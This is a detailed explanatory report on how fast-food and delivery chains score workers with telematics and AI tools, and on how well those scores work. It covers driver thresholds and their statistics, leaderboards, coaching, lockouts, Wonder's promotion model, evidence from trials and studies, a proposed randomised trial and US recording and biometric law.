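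Thresholds and consequences are just as adjustable. Motive's *Driver Rewards*, a help page for fleet managers, explains how to set their own thresholds, points and prizes. Dispatch, a delivery platform outside fast food, gives drivers a warning and online training if they take on too many orders and deliver late. More serious problems can bring an immediate suspension of up to seven days and a one-to-one coaching call. Burger King told Durbin that the phrases Patty counts are "one of many signals" for managers, which suggests that no particular count triggers a consequence.

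Some managers also have more power to overrule a score than others. Deleting an unfair hard stop from the record restores the driver's average, but if a manager can only agree to ignore it, the driver starts the next trip closer to the threshold.

### The 85 rule at one Domino's

Corrin Kearney had been delivering pizzas for a few months when their store in North Texas asked them to install the app. Kearney soon learned that it scored every route they drove and that the results went up on a leaderboard in the store. Drivers there have to keep their scores above 85. Managers write up anyone below that, and the driver is eventually locked out of the Domino's system, Kearney told Waite.

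As a driver captain, Kearney has to write up colleagues, although in Kearney's experience the app doesn't account for many real situations on the road. "It's infuriating," Kearney said. A captain may know that a colleague lost points at a junction where everyone has to brake hard but, by Kearney's account, must still write that colleague up.

This is one worker's account of one store, and neither Domino's nor Drivosity responded to Waite's requests for comment. Wilkins writes that "too many low scores" can get a driver locked out, but it is unclear how many write-ups lead to a lockout, how long it lasts, and whether a manager or the software imposes it. It is also unclear whether the 85 applies to single trips or to an average.

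CalAmp describes a gentler rule in its 2023 case study. Drivers who score 80 or below are flagged as more likely to have an accident, and stores coach them. Kearney's store would write up a driver for a score of 83 or 79. Under CalAmp's rule, a driver with 83 wouldn't need coaching, and one with 79 would only be coached. Drivers lose points for the same four behaviours in both accounts, so the difference doesn't come from the sensor. Somebody chose a stricter rule for Kearney's store, though Waite doesn't report whether it was the manager, the franchisee or the chain. CalAmp supplies the hardware and has little reason to mention dismissals, so some of the stores it describes may also discipline drivers.

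Even within Domino's, franchisees can use different driver scores. Netradyne's *RPM Pizza* describes another Domino's franchisee, whose drivers get immediate AI coaching in the car and a score out of 1,000. They can review events and follow recommendations in a mobile app. A driver who moves between franchisees should ask about the rules again.

### How often a good driver falls below 85

Whether 85 is a harsh threshold depends on how many trip scores the store averages. Suppose a driver's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 6, so about two-thirds of trips score between 84 and 96. Suppose also that the trips are independent, so a bad trip doesn't change the chance that the next one is bad. The bell curve is only an approximation, because real scores can't exceed 100.

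The standard deviation of an average is the standard deviation of one trip divided by the square root of the number of trips. For five trips it is 6 ÷ √5, or about 2.7, and for 25 trips it is 6 ÷ 5, or 1.2. The threshold is five points below this driver's usual score. That is less than one standard deviation for a single trip, but more than four for an average of 25. The table compares this driver with two others whose scores vary by the same amount:

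| Score averaged over | Chance of falling below 85 for a driver who averages 90 | For a driver who averages 86 | For a driver who averages 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trip | 20% | 43% | 69% |
| 5 trips | 3% | 35% | 87% |
| 25 trips | 0.002% | 20% | 99% |

Averaging scores over more trips makes it harder for a driver who should be caught to avoid it, and is better for everyone else. A driver who averages 82 avoids being caught about three times in ten when judged on a single trip, but almost never when judged on the average of 25 trips.

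More checks also make a false warning more likely. If the good driver makes 15 trips in a shift, on average three will score below 85, and about 97% of shifts will include at least one. A five-trip average has only a 3% chance of falling below 85, but a store that checks three of these averages a shift, five shifts a week, will find at least one below 85 in nearly two weeks out of five. With 25-trip averages, the same driver has roughly a one in 400 chance of a false warning in a whole year.

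Scores from the same shift tend to rise and fall together because the trips share the same rain, traffic and roadworks. If the scores of any two trips in a shift have a correlation of 0.3, the good driver's chance of a five-trip average below 85 rises from 3% to about 10%. Even with 25 trips in one shift, the chance would be about 7%. So the trips should come from several shifts. Averaging also does not remove recurring unfairness, such as a driver always getting the orders on the far side of a short highway ramp.

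A store can use the same arithmetic to choose a threshold. Suppose it considers a driver who averages 88 acceptable and wants to warn such a driver by mistake less than once in 1,000 checks. The threshold can be about 84 for 25-trip averages, but it would have to be about 69 for single trips, which would miss a lot of bad driving. A rule of 85 is therefore fairly reasonable for a 25-trip average but poor for a single delivery, so it matters a lot whether Kearney's store applies it to averages or to single deliveries.

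Research on real driving suggests that 25 trips may not be enough. *Estimating the Necessary Amount of Driving Data for Assessing Driving Behavior* (Stavrakaki, Tselentis and colleagues, 2020) used smartphone recordings from 29 drivers to estimate how many trips it took for each driver's rates of hard braking, hard acceleration, speeding and phone use to settle. On average it took around 80 trips for the more aggressive drivers and 100 for the more cautious ones, although no single number suited everybody. Drivers generally needed more trips if the trips were short, as pizza deliveries mostly are. The test was strict, requiring the running average to barely move for five trips in a row, and a store needs less precision than that to tell a score of 90 from one of 80.

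Shichrur and Ratzon (2023), in *Optimal Duration of In-Vehicle Data Recorder Monitoring to Assess Bus Driver Behavior*, found that motion sensors needed about 170 hours of an Israeli bus driver's work to give a stable pattern, with an expected error of 10%. A pizza driver who works 25 hours a week and spends three-quarters of that time driving would take about nine weeks to record that many hours. The other study's 80 to 100 trips would take just over a week at 75 deliveries a week. The two studies define stability differently, and driving a city bus is not much like delivering pizza, but both support waiting longer than a shift before disciplining anyone.

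Waiting leaves a dangerous driver on the road, so a store can review extreme events separately. If the record shows someone doing 60 mph on a residential street, a manager should check the map and talk to the driver that evening, whatever the driver's average is.

### Leaderboards

Eurofound's *Platform work* (2025) defines gamification as adding game elements such as points, badges and leaderboards to activities that aren't games. The idea is old in the workplace, as employee-of-the-month awards show. A digital leaderboard costs almost nothing to run once the scores exist, and a manager will find it harder to favour friends when everybody can see the same figures. Drivosity reports that experienced drivers think its product "levels the playing field" because it measures more than delivery times. That is a fair point, because delivery times alone make a careful driver look worse than a reckless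 colleague who is two minutes faster.

But a ranking puts someone last even when everyone is good. If five equally good drivers all average 90 in the long run, again with a standard deviation of 6 and independent trips, the typical gap between first and last place will be about 3.6 points after a shift of 15 trips each. After a week of 75 trips each, it will still be about 1.6 points, and the order will change the following week. Samsara's weekly reset gives the driver in last place a fresh chance, but it also discards the data that would have shown the drivers were equally good.

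The best evidence on public rankings comes from a large American transport company that was fitting its trucks with recorders. For *The Contingent Effect of Management Practices* (2015), Blader, Gartenberg and Prat randomly assigned sites either to show drivers only their own results or to post everyone's, by name or by employee number. The drivers had no explicit bonus scheme, and promotion mostly went by seniority, so any effect had to come from the posting itself.

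The results depended on whether a site had begun the company's teamwork programme, which was still being rolled out. Relative to the control group, drivers' fuel efficiency rose by 4.5% at sites the programme hadn't reached and fell by 10.7% at sites where it had begun. Only the lists with names had an effect. A summary of the published version, Microeconomic Insights' *Performance management and workplace culture*, puts the difference between the two kinds of site at 15% to 27% of a standard deviation in driving efficiency, which sounds much less dramatic. It adds that the best quarter of drivers at the teamwork sites reduced their effort. The researchers' explanation is that these drivers didn't want to show up their colleagues. When the company saw the results, it immediately stopped posting the lists.

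The researchers didn't choose which sites got the teamwork programme, so those sites may have differed in other ways, although the result held up when they compared similar sites. They also measured fuel and idling, not safety. Earlier experiments on telling workers how they compare with others had mixed results, and Blader and colleagues suggest workplace culture as one possible reason. A leaderboard will probably work less well in a pizza store where drivers cover for each other and help in the kitchen between runs than in one where they mostly work alone. Replacing names with numbers won't help much in a crew of six, because they will soon work out who is who.

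### Coaching in private

Coaching suits an imprecise score because the driver can explain what happened before anybody draws a conclusion. If the score was wrong, the store has wasted only ten minutes. Mentor sends drivers three- to five-minute training videos based on their performance, and additional coaching when the score falls below a set threshold. The videos are cheap and don't embarrass anyone, but a video about following distance won't help a driver who braked because a child ran into the road, which a manager can find out by asking before assigning it.

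The content of the coach's advice matters too. Insurers that price policies by how people drive usually give feedback on several behaviours at once. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025) suspected that this was not the best method, because drivers got no specific goals to work towards in steps and could not choose what to concentrate on, so it designed a randomised trial to test this. A driver who loses most points when leaving the same car park can follow advice to take that turn more slowly much more easily than advice to "get your score up".

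Coaching can also become discipline. If the manager keeps notes of each session and the franchisee later cites them as grounds for dismissal, the driver has in effect been receiving warnings without the chance to contest them. Stores can promise in writing to use the notes only for coaching. Without such a promise, drivers have good reason to say as little as possible, and the manager won't learn what is affecting their scores.

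### Cash bonuses

Workers are likely to prefer bonuses to warnings, and losing a bonus because of a false alarm does less harm than losing a job. Riley's cash bonuses are a more substantial reward than a badge or a place on a screen. GZERO Media says the software suggests these bonuses, which leaves room for a manager to decide.

Problems often arise at the threshold. Suppose a store pays $25 to every driver whose weekly average is at least 95. A driver whose long-run average is 95 will miss the bonus in about half of all weeks by luck alone, and a driver who averages 94.9 one week gets nothing, while a colleague who averages 95 gets $25 for practically the same driving. If the store instead paid a dollar for each point above 70, they would get $24.90 and $25. Drivers will also come to count on a regular bonus, and then losing it will feel like a fine.

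Money also gives people a reason to meet the measure in ways the store didn't intend. A driver can avoid a hard stop by rolling through a stop sign, and none of DriveScore's four measures would directly record that. A driver who is just above the threshold late on Sunday may try to pass a cross-town delivery to someone else.

Improving one worker's figures can worsen another's. In the anonymous Glassdoor review *Fun people, but poor scheduling and management practices*, a Domino's driver paid in pounds complains of bad metrics caused by staff marking food as ready and assigning it to the driver while it was still in the oven. The driver doesn't say why, and nobody can check an anonymous review, but a store that pays bonuses for kitchen times gives staff another reason to dispatch orders early.

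Informal penalties are harder to notice. QSR Web lists scheduling as something a score can influence, and a driver who stops getting Friday night shifts loses tips but gets no warning to dispute. Comparing the rota before and after a low score may be the only way to show a connection.

### Lockouts

One argument for automatic rules is that they can stop a dangerous driver before the next delivery instead of after a meeting the following week. Another is that they treat the manager's friends like everybody else. Both arguments assume the score is accurate for the individual worker, and they are weakest when a store counts single trips.

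An invented rule might lock out any driver with three trips below 85 in one shift. Even though this allows two bad trips, a driver who makes 15 trips a shift and averages 90 would be locked out in about 61% of shifts. A manager would see within a day or two that the rule was absurd. A milder version that locked out each good driver once or twice a year could run for a long time before anyone realised that chance was causing the dismissals.

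Amazon Flex, which uses independent contractors to deliver Amazon's packages, shows what can happen when no manager is involved. According to *When Algorithms Manage Humans*, a summary of a Bloomberg report, some drivers said that the automated system had unfairly downgraded their performance and ended their work without warning. Their claims may not carry over to pizza drivers, who are usually employees with a manager in the building. But a franchisee loses the benefit of having a manager if nobody on site can reverse a lockout.

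Whatever human review the law requires, a store can name someone on each shift with the authority to restore access and the time to hear the driver's explanation. It can also pay the driver for the rest of the shift while that person investigates, which gives the store a financial reason to track false alarms.

The reviewer has to be free to disagree with the score, unlike Kearney, a captain who can see the problem and still has to write the warning. If captains never set aside a low score in hundreds of cases, they are probably just copying the number onto the warning form. Unless the form has a space for the driver's explanation and somebody fills it in, a franchisee's human resources department may open a driver's file six months later and find three warnings for low scores but no mention of the short ramp.

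### Promotion by algorithm at Wonder

Wonder, a food company with 135 food halls in the eastern United States, uses an AI system to help decide whom to promote. The company's founder, Marc Lore, describes the system in *‘It’s very objective’* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Every six months, at least a dozen co-workers rate an employee's performance, behaviour and leadership. The AI combines these ratings with written feedback to produce a performance report. The company adds a figure called "value above replacement", which measures how hard it would be to replace the employee with someone at the same level.

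From these, Lore says, the AI "basically calculates whether or not you should be promoted", and he calls it "very objective". It also calculates how long people should stay in a job before moving up. Lore argues that a standard process reduces personal bias and possible discrimination against women and minority employees. It is unclear from the article whether the system covers kitchen staff as well as office staff.

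The process has advantages over a promotion based on one manager's opinion. One hostile colleague among twelve can't lower the average much, and six months is a much better period to judge someone on than a single shift. But the system is better described as "consistent" than "objective". Its inputs are still opinions, unlike motion-sensor readings. If each rater is equally likely to be too harsh or too generous, the errors will partly cancel out. If everyone rates a quiet colleague half a point too low, the average will be half a point too low, and the error will carry into anything the AI calculates from it. Difficulty of replacement is also an odd measure of merit, because it depends on the local job market and an employee can raise it by refusing to teach anyone else the job.

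Managers can overrule the AI if they make a convincing argument that it missed something. Lore says there are only a handful of exceptions in each period, and fewer every time, because "the model is getting smarter". That may be true, since the company can use the disagreements to change the model. But exceptions would also fall if managers had stopped arguing, and they may have, since accepting a recommendation takes no effort, while opposing one means preparing a case against a system the founder calls objective. Wonder could find out which explanation is right by asking managers to write down their own decisions before they see the AI's.

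## Testing whether scoring improves safety, sales or service

Bonuses, warnings and lockouts are hard to justify unless scoring makes deliveries safer, raises sales or improves service. Vendors report large safety gains. According to Drivosity's *Domino's Franchise Reports Huge Reduction in Auto Incidents* (2019), Team Cowabunga, a Domino's franchisee with 113 stores in Georgia, Alabama and South Carolina, had 69% fewer driver safety incidents after adopting Drivosity's tracking in 2018. CalAmp says another franchisee's claims fell from four per store a year to under one. Netradyne reports that RPM Pizza's at-fault accidents fell by 66% in its first quarter using Netradyne's system.

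All three figures compare a franchisee with its own past. They may well be accurate, but they don't show how many accidents would have happened without the software.

### Before and after

Drivosity's announcement doesn't define an incident or give a count. A 69% fall could mean a drop from 13 incidents to 4 or from 1,300 to 400. The larger drop is very unlikely to be chance, but the smaller one could be. If 17 incidents are spread at random over two equal periods, the second period will have four or fewer about once in 40 times, and a vendor with many customers can choose to write about one that had such a drop.

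CalAmp reports claims per store. It describes the franchisee as "now operating 45 locations", so the number of stores may have changed since the years with four claims per store. If any newer stores make fewer deliveries, claims per store would fall even if everyone drove as before. Claims per 100,000 deliveries would be a better measure.

A bigger problem is that franchisees tend to buy safety software after a bad year. Team Cowabunga's accident costs were rising before it adopted Drivosity. Drivosity describes another franchisee, with more than 50 units, that became a customer after a year with two seven-figure claims. If claims of that size occur at random and the franchisee averages one every five years, there is an 82% chance that the following year will have none, even if the software has no effect.

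The same thing happens with ordinary crashes. If 100 franchisees each average 10 crashes a year, about eight of them will have 15 or more in any given year by bad luck. Those eight will average about 16 crashes that year and 10 the next, a fall of 38% without any change in how people drive. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Franchisees also change other things at the same time. Geotab, another telematics company, lists lower insurance costs among the benefits for Team Goliath, a Domino's franchisee whose policy for cars it doesn't own fell from more than $120,000 a year to $10,000. But Team Goliath had also spent $1.8 million on its own fleet, and a policy covering drivers' cars costs less once the drivers stop using them.

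Even a lower premium for the same cars may not show that scoring improved safety. Drivosity's customer with the two huge claims showed its new scoring system to six insurers and saved $220,000 in the first year. The insurers had not yet seen a year of claims under the new system. Only one insurer had previously been willing to quote for the franchisee, so competition may explain part of the saving. The further $330,000 it saved at renewal is stronger evidence, because by then the insurers had some results to look at.

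A comparison group solves most of these problems. If claims fall from four per store to one at restaurants that adopt scoring, and from four to three at similar restaurants that don't, the best estimate of scoring's effect is a fall of two claims per store, not three. Assigning restaurants to the groups at random means only chance can make the groups differ at the start, and with enough restaurants those differences will be small.

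### The AAA Foundation's trial

The AAA Foundation's trial used random assignment to test whether feedback changes how people drive. Ebert, McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving*, recruited American drivers through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. A phone app recorded their driving for six weeks without giving them any feedback. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,449 of them to four groups for the next 12 weeks:

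- **Control:** 372 drivers got no feedback, although the app kept recording.
- **Standard feedback:** 369 drivers got a weekly text message with their scores for speeding, braking, acceleration and phone use.
- **Assigned goal:** 356 drivers got a weekly target for one behaviour, initially the one with their lowest score.
- **Chosen goal:** 352 drivers picked the behaviour and the target themselves.

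Everyone could earn up to $150 for taking part. Drivers in the three feedback groups also got weekly safety tips and could earn up to $100 more, depending on their overall score at the end. These are the results for the 12 weeks, with the driving figures adjusted for differences between the drivers:

| | Control | Standard feedback | Assigned goal | Chosen goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of speeding per hour | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
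| Hard stops per 100 miles | 9.7 | 7.8 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| Rapid accelerations per 100 miles | 11.5 | 9.2 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Minutes of handheld phone use per hour | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Drivers who reported a crash | 5.2% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 5.9% |

The feedback groups sped 11% to 13% less than the control group, braked hard 16% to 21% less often and accelerated rapidly 16% to 25% less often. The three kinds of feedback worked about equally well, so concentrating on one behaviour at a time had no clear advantage.

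Drivers with standard feedback went from 8.5 hard stops per 100 miles before the feedback to about 7.8 during it, a fall of roughly 8%. Over the same period, the control group's rate rose from 8.8 to 9.7. Comparing only the first group's rates before and during feedback would have missed more than half of the benefit, so vendors can also benefit from a trial with a control group.

Feedback didn't reduce phone use, probably because the scores made it look like a minor problem. At the start, drivers used a handheld phone for 3.8 minutes of every hour and sped for 2.4, yet they averaged 92.5 out of 100 for phone use and only 71 for speeding. As a result, only 4% of drivers in the assigned-goal group began with a target for phone use. Ebert and colleagues recommend making the scores for different behaviours comparable before showing them to drivers. Otherwise, people will work on the behaviour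 with the lowest score, even if another is more dangerous.

The feedback and the chance to earn a bonus ended after 12 weeks, but the app kept recording for another six. The feedback groups' overall scores stayed at about 79, against 76 for the control group, and their drivers still spent less time speeding. The evidence on hard stops was weaker, as only the assigned-goal group was still clearly below the control group. Drivers didn't return to their old habits as soon as the money stopped, but six weeks is too short to rule out that they eventually would.

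Whether feedback prevents crashes remains unknown. The crash figures come from a survey at the end of the 12 weeks and cover the previous 18 weeks, so a third of that period was before the feedback began. The groups were also too small, as the researchers would have needed about 7,000 drivers in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the crash rate from 5.2% to 4.2%.

Hard stops fell by about a fifth, much less than the 69% fall in incidents. Scoring may have a stronger effect at work than it had on these volunteers, or much of the improvement vendors report may have had other causes.

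### Volunteers with a bonus, employees with a job to lose

The volunteers had answered an advertisement that included the words "Be safer" and "Get $150", so they were presumably more open to advice than a pizza driver whose manager has just announced a new app. They also had little to lose. The feedback groups' better driving earned them an average of only $2.67 more than the control group's driving would have earned, whereas a low score at Corrin Kearney's store can lead to a lockout.

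A threat like that could have a larger effect, because people who need the job have more reason to brake gently. They also have more reason to hide a minor crash or stop the app from recording. One of the trial's safety tips was to slam on the brakes if that was needed to prevent a crash. That advice is easier to follow when a hard stop might cost a few cents than when it might lead to a written warning.

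Another tip was to leave three minutes earlier for a 20-mile trip instead of driving 10 mph over the limit. A volunteer driving to work can do that, but a delivery driver has to wait until the pizza is ready.

The trial also didn't test the effect of recording people, because the app recorded all four groups. A restaurant that introduces driver scoring may start recording, feedback, a leaderboard and discipline in the same week. The trial provides evidence only for regular private feedback with a small reward.

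### Uber drivers and Chicago taxis

Uber drivers, like pizza drivers, can lose their work over a score. Athey, Castillo and Chandar (2019), in *Service Quality in the Gig Economy*, compared 7.8 million trips on UberX, Uber's main service, with 164,000 trips in licensed taxis booked through Uber. The trips took place in and around Chicago in early 2017. UberX drivers got warnings, and could eventually lose access to the app, if passengers rated them too low, while taxi drivers faced no such process.

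In this 2019 draft, the researchers found that UberX driving was slightly better than taxi driving, by 0.16 standard deviations, on trips with similar routes and times. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average UberX trip would score better than about 56% of taxi trips, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

The published version, *Service Quality on Online Platforms*, does not report even this small advantage and describes the two groups' driving as comparable. The 0.16 figure is therefore a superseded result and not sound evidence for scoring. *How Uber Steers Its Drivers Toward Better Performance* (Savchuk, 2025) explains that UberX drivers did better on speeding and on sudden braking and acceleration, while taxi drivers used their phones less and took quicker routes.

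Neither version isolates the effect of ratings. Taxi drivers had taken a two-week course and passed an exam, and many leased their cars, whereas UberX drivers typically owned theirs. The researchers also based their measure of quality on the kinds of driving that passengers rated highly. Passengers prefer gentle braking but also like to arrive on time, so the measure doesn't reflect safety alone.

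The researchers' evidence on warnings is more useful to a restaurant. Uber first warned an UberX driver only after at least 25 rated trips, and only if the driver's average rating was below 4.6 stars over both the last 50 trips and the last 500. It removed drivers only if their average was below 4.4, and only after further warnings and a chance to take a course. A system that judges single deliveries would act much sooner. Savchuk reports that drivers improved after one warning and continued to drive better after Uber told them they were no longer at risk. But drivers get a warning after a run of poor ratings, so some improvement was likely even without one. In the 2019 draft, drivers handled their phones less after a warning but braked hard almost as often as before.

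Uber also ran a randomised experiment, which avoids the problem of regression to the mean. All drivers already received a weekly summary of their driving. Uber gave a random selection of them a dashboard that also showed individual trips and parts of trips. Athey and colleagues found a small improvement, mainly among the 10% of drivers who had been driving worst. Access to the dashboard closed at most about a twentieth of the gap between those drivers and everyone else. The effect was stronger in San Francisco, and there was no sign of one in New York. Chandar worked for Uber when the team completed the draft, but such modest results do little to promote the company.

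The dashboard gave drivers information without adding a penalty. Pizza stores could copy it cheaply by showing drivers where they lost points, though most of the benefit would probably come from a few drivers.

### Theft alerts in restaurants

The evidence that monitoring can raise restaurant sales is stronger, although it comes from software that looks for theft. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 table-service restaurants in five American chains that adopted Restaurant Guard between 2010 and 2012. The software searched till records for signs that servers were keeping customers' money. In the most common scam, a server took payment for a drink, moved the drink to another table's bill, reprinted the first bill without it and pocketed the difference. Managers got a weekly report of suspected thefts with the servers' names.

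The order of installation depended on the vendor's schedule and apparently not on how much staff were stealing. Although the order wasn't random, this let the researchers use restaurants still waiting for the software as a comparison group. The vendor also ran the software on old till records, without showing managers the results, so the researchers could measure theft in the same way before and after installation.

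After installation, suspected theft fell by about $24 a week per restaurant, or 22%. Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, or about 7%, and tips rose by about 0.3 percentage points from an average of 14.8%. Most of the improvement came from servers who already worked there rather than from more honest replacements.

Pierce and colleagues' main explanation for the extra revenue is that servers who could no longer steal made up the lost income by selling more and earning better tips. Some of the revenue may also be money that servers would previously have stolen undetected, since the software flagged only blatant cases. Managers may also have spent less time looking for thieves and more on service. In the published version, Pierce and colleagues (2015) also consider whether staff worked harder because the restaurant seemed fairer, or because they felt managers were watching them more closely in general.

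The main explanation doesn't apply well to fast food. A cashier who gets no tips gains nothing from selling a larger drink unless the restaurant pays a bonus for it. Restaurant Guard also differed from most worker scores in that its designers preferred to miss thefts rather than accuse an honest server. Most managers were reluctant to fire anyone over the reports, and many apparently just told staff that the software was there.

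At the same time, the restaurants adopted a second product that ranked servers on ten measures and sent managers the rankings each week. These rankings could have affected the results, but bartenders, whom the software didn't rank, showed similar gains in sales and tips, and managers said they rarely used the rankings. So the theft alerts probably raised sales more than the individual performance scores did, though the scores are closer to what vendors sell to fast-food chains.

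### Performance, stress and resignations

Research on monitoring in general is less encouraging. According to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, a 2022 meta-analysis by the management researcher Daniel Ravid combined the results of studies covering more than 23,000 people in laboratories and workplaces, including call centres, offices and police patrols. It found no link between the level of monitoring and performance, but monitoring tended to increase stress. Cornelius König's 2025 review also found little to suggest that electronic surveillance improves performance.

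These findings are compatible with the AAA Foundation's trial, in which the groups that received feedback and a chance to earn money improved, while the control group, which was also observed, didn't. Recording people probably does little unless somebody uses the record to help them. Ravid, White and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found no gain in performance from monitoring without an explicit purpose. An average across many workplaces can also hide the difference between systems that help and systems that do harm.

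In one of the harmful cases, a 2020 study described by Scientific American, electronically monitored truck drivers were less likely to exceed their daily limit on driving hours but more likely to crash. They may have hurried to finish within the limit. If so, monitoring made them follow one rule but drive less safely, which could also happen at a pizza store that measures both driving and delivery times.

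Newer research suggests that how employers introduce and explain monitoring matters a good deal. In a 2024 study of remote workers on Upwork, a platform for freelancers, top performers' productivity fell by nearly 20% when they were given the option to turn off monitoring software but not told why. It didn't fall when they were told they had earned the option through good work. Ravid's analysis found that workers who clearly understood how their employer monitored them and how it would use the data felt more fairly treated and were more satisfied with their jobs than those who got little explanation.

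In another 2024 study, of more than 3,500 Canadian workers, those who thought their employer was watching them reported more pressure and stress, and less autonomy and privacy. This agrees with Ravid's findings but doesn't prove that monitoring caused the stress, because stressed workers may be more likely to notice surveillance. The Inland Empire Labor and Community Center's *Protecting Workers in the Age of AI* also lists stress and fear of discipline among the effects that workers report, particularly in warehouses and logistics.

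Figures on staff turnover are scarcer. In the restaurant theft study, turnover changed little overall after the software arrived. Servers with a record of suspected theft became more likely to leave, and other servers became less likely to. Few departures came within two weeks of a theft report, so most of those who left had probably quit rather than been fired. Honest servers also worked about two hours more a week, perhaps because managers gave them more shifts. These results were good for the restaurants, but they depended on alerts that mostly identified real thieves. A system that regularly blames good drivers for other people's mistakes may make those drivers more likely to leave.

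None of these studies randomly assigned some workers to coaching and others to punishment based on the same score. The AAA Foundation's trial and Uber's dashboard gave drivers information without a new threat, and both improved driving at least a little. Uber's warnings carried a threat, but the company didn't assign them at random. Restaurant Guard could have led to dismissals but rarely did. So there is some experimental evidence for coaching, but it is largely an assumption that written warnings and lockouts add any benefit.

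### Friendliness scores and better service

These studies also didn't test whether a friendliness score improves service. The nearest evidence comes from a call-centre field study in *The Invisible Eye*, in which employees who were assessed more often had better call quality. Frequent assessment may have helped them, or better-run teams may have assessed people more often.

The larger tips in the theft study suggest that restaurant staff can improve service when they have a reason to. Uber drivers also got higher ratings from passengers after a warning. In both cases customers judged the service, whereas Burger King's friendliness score comes from software that counts phrases.

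Scientific American discusses Patty but cites no evidence that it has improved service. To test whether it has, Burger King would need to compare customer satisfaction at restaurants with the score and at similar restaurants without it.

### A trial that a chain could run

Consider a chain with 160 restaurants that wants to introduce driver scoring. It could randomly assign 40 to each of four groups for a year:

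- **No scoring:** The restaurants carry on as before.
- **Recording only:** The software records driving, but nobody at the restaurant sees the scores.
- **Coaching:** Drivers see their own scores and discuss them privately with a coach, who can't discipline them.
- **Coaching and discipline:** Drivers get the same coaching, but low scores can also lead to warnings and lockouts.

Comparing "no scoring" with "recording only" would show whether recording changes anything. Comparing "recording only" with "coaching" would show whether feedback helps, and comparing the two coaching groups would show the effect of adding discipline. Managers in every group that records driving should still get an alert about extreme speeding.

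The chain should assign whole restaurants rather than individual drivers, because drivers at the same store talk to each other and see the same screens. It can first sort restaurants into sets of four with similar claims, delivery numbers and surroundings, then randomly assign one from each set to each group. If one manager runs several restaurants, those restaurants should all go into the same group.

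The smaller the effect of scoring, the more restaurants a trial needs to detect it. Suppose restaurants average four claims a year, as CalAmp's customer did, and claims occur at random. If scoring cuts the average to one, a trial with five restaurants in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. For the same chance of detecting a smaller fall, each group would need 40 restaurants if the fall were about 29%, and nearly 90 if it were 20%. Real trials would need more, because restaurants differ from one another more than this calculation assumes, but a vendor that expects claims to fall by three-quarters could test that with a fairly small trial. Team Cowabunga could have run one by introducing scoring at half of its 113 stores a year later than at the rest.

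The chain should decide what to measure before it starts. If it checks ten unrelated outcomes and each has a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. Ebert and colleagues avoided this by registering their plan publicly and naming overall driving safety as their main outcome. A delivery chain could name crashes and also commit to publishing the following:

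| Outcome | How to measure it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes and injuries | Insurance and workers' compensation claims per 100,000 deliveries | Higher driving scores without fewer crashes |
| Unreported crashes | Anonymous survey of drivers | Workers hiding accidents to avoid discipline |
| Resignations and dismissals | Payroll records for everyone employed during the trial | Staff losses that offset the savings |
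| Deliveries and sales | Totals per hour worked, after refunds | Whether a vendor's promised gains appear |
| Service | Ratings from customers who don't know which group the restaurant is in | Polite phrases that customers don't value |
| Stress | The same anonymous survey before and during the trial | Pressure that sales figures miss |

The scores aren't on the list because workers in the coaching groups will be trying to raise them, so a higher score shows only that the workers responded. Scores can also rise because people leave. If ten drivers average 90 and two average 60, the restaurant's average is 85. When those two quit, it rises to 90, although nobody is driving better. Counting claims and resignations for the whole restaurant avoids mistaking such a rise for successful coaching.

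A chain could test sales or friendliness scores with the same design by changing the software and making sales or customers' ratings the main outcome. When testing sales scores, it should also measure how long customers queue, because a longer pitch may sell more drinks but drive away customers who don't want to wait.

Someone other than the vendor should analyse the results, and the chain should agree in advance to publish them even if they are disappointing. The chain should also report the costs and benefits together. Suppose the restaurants with coaching and discipline have 10 fewer claims than those with coaching alone, but 60 more resignations. The chain may still prefer discipline if the claims involve serious injuries, or it may keep the coaching and drop the lockouts. Franchisees and workers could not judge that choice from the number of claims alone.

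## Checking the law and contesting a score

A chain's use of scoring could be illegal even if such a trial found that it reduces crashes. Most American workers have at-will jobs, so their employer can dismiss them for any reason that no particular law forbids. A faulty score is not, by itself, a forbidden reason under federal law, so a restaurant could legally dismiss someone over a score that is plainly wrong.

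No general federal law requires an employer to tell workers that software scores them, show them the data, explain the formula or have a person check the result. Older laws on recording, discrimination, organising and wages do apply to scores, so Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center was overstating a little when she told Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, that for electronic monitoring "there are literally no rules of the road". California and the European Union have also added newer laws, so as of December 2026 a worker's rights depend heavily on where the restaurant is.

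### Recording, tracking and voiceprints

Federal wiretap law generally allows a recording if one party to the conversation consents. A worker who knowingly wears a recording headset has probably consented, which is enough for conversations with customers in Texas and other states with the same rule. The wearer's consent doesn't cover two colleagues chatting nearby if neither knows the headset is recording.

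California is stricter, requiring everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone uses an electronic device to record it or eavesdrop on it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026). Because the rule also covers eavesdropping, Burger King's statement that Patty doesn't record conversations would not be enough to show that it complies. It is less clear whether a drive-through order is confidential. Customers can hardly expect privacy when they order within earshot of the next car, though they have a better case when they read out a card number over the phone. In August 2025, a federal judge in California let a customer's lawsuit go ahead against ConverseNow, whose voice AI had answered a call to a Domino's. A clear sign at the lane and a written notice to staff would remove most of the legal risk at little cost.

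Driving scores involve no speech, so the relevant laws are those on tracking. Texas and California generally make it a crime to put a tracker on somebody else's vehicle without consent. CalAmp's statement that employers cannot install devices in employees' cars is too absolute because it leaves out consent. A driver who attaches the roof sign has probably consented, but in California the consent has to come from the vehicle's registered owner or lessee, who may be a parent rather than the driver.

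Illinois has the best-known law on voiceprints, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before collecting a voiceprint, a company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. Employers can make signing the release a condition of the job. People can sue over a violation without proving further harm, for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted deliberately. Texas also requires notice and consent, but only its attorney general can enforce the rule.

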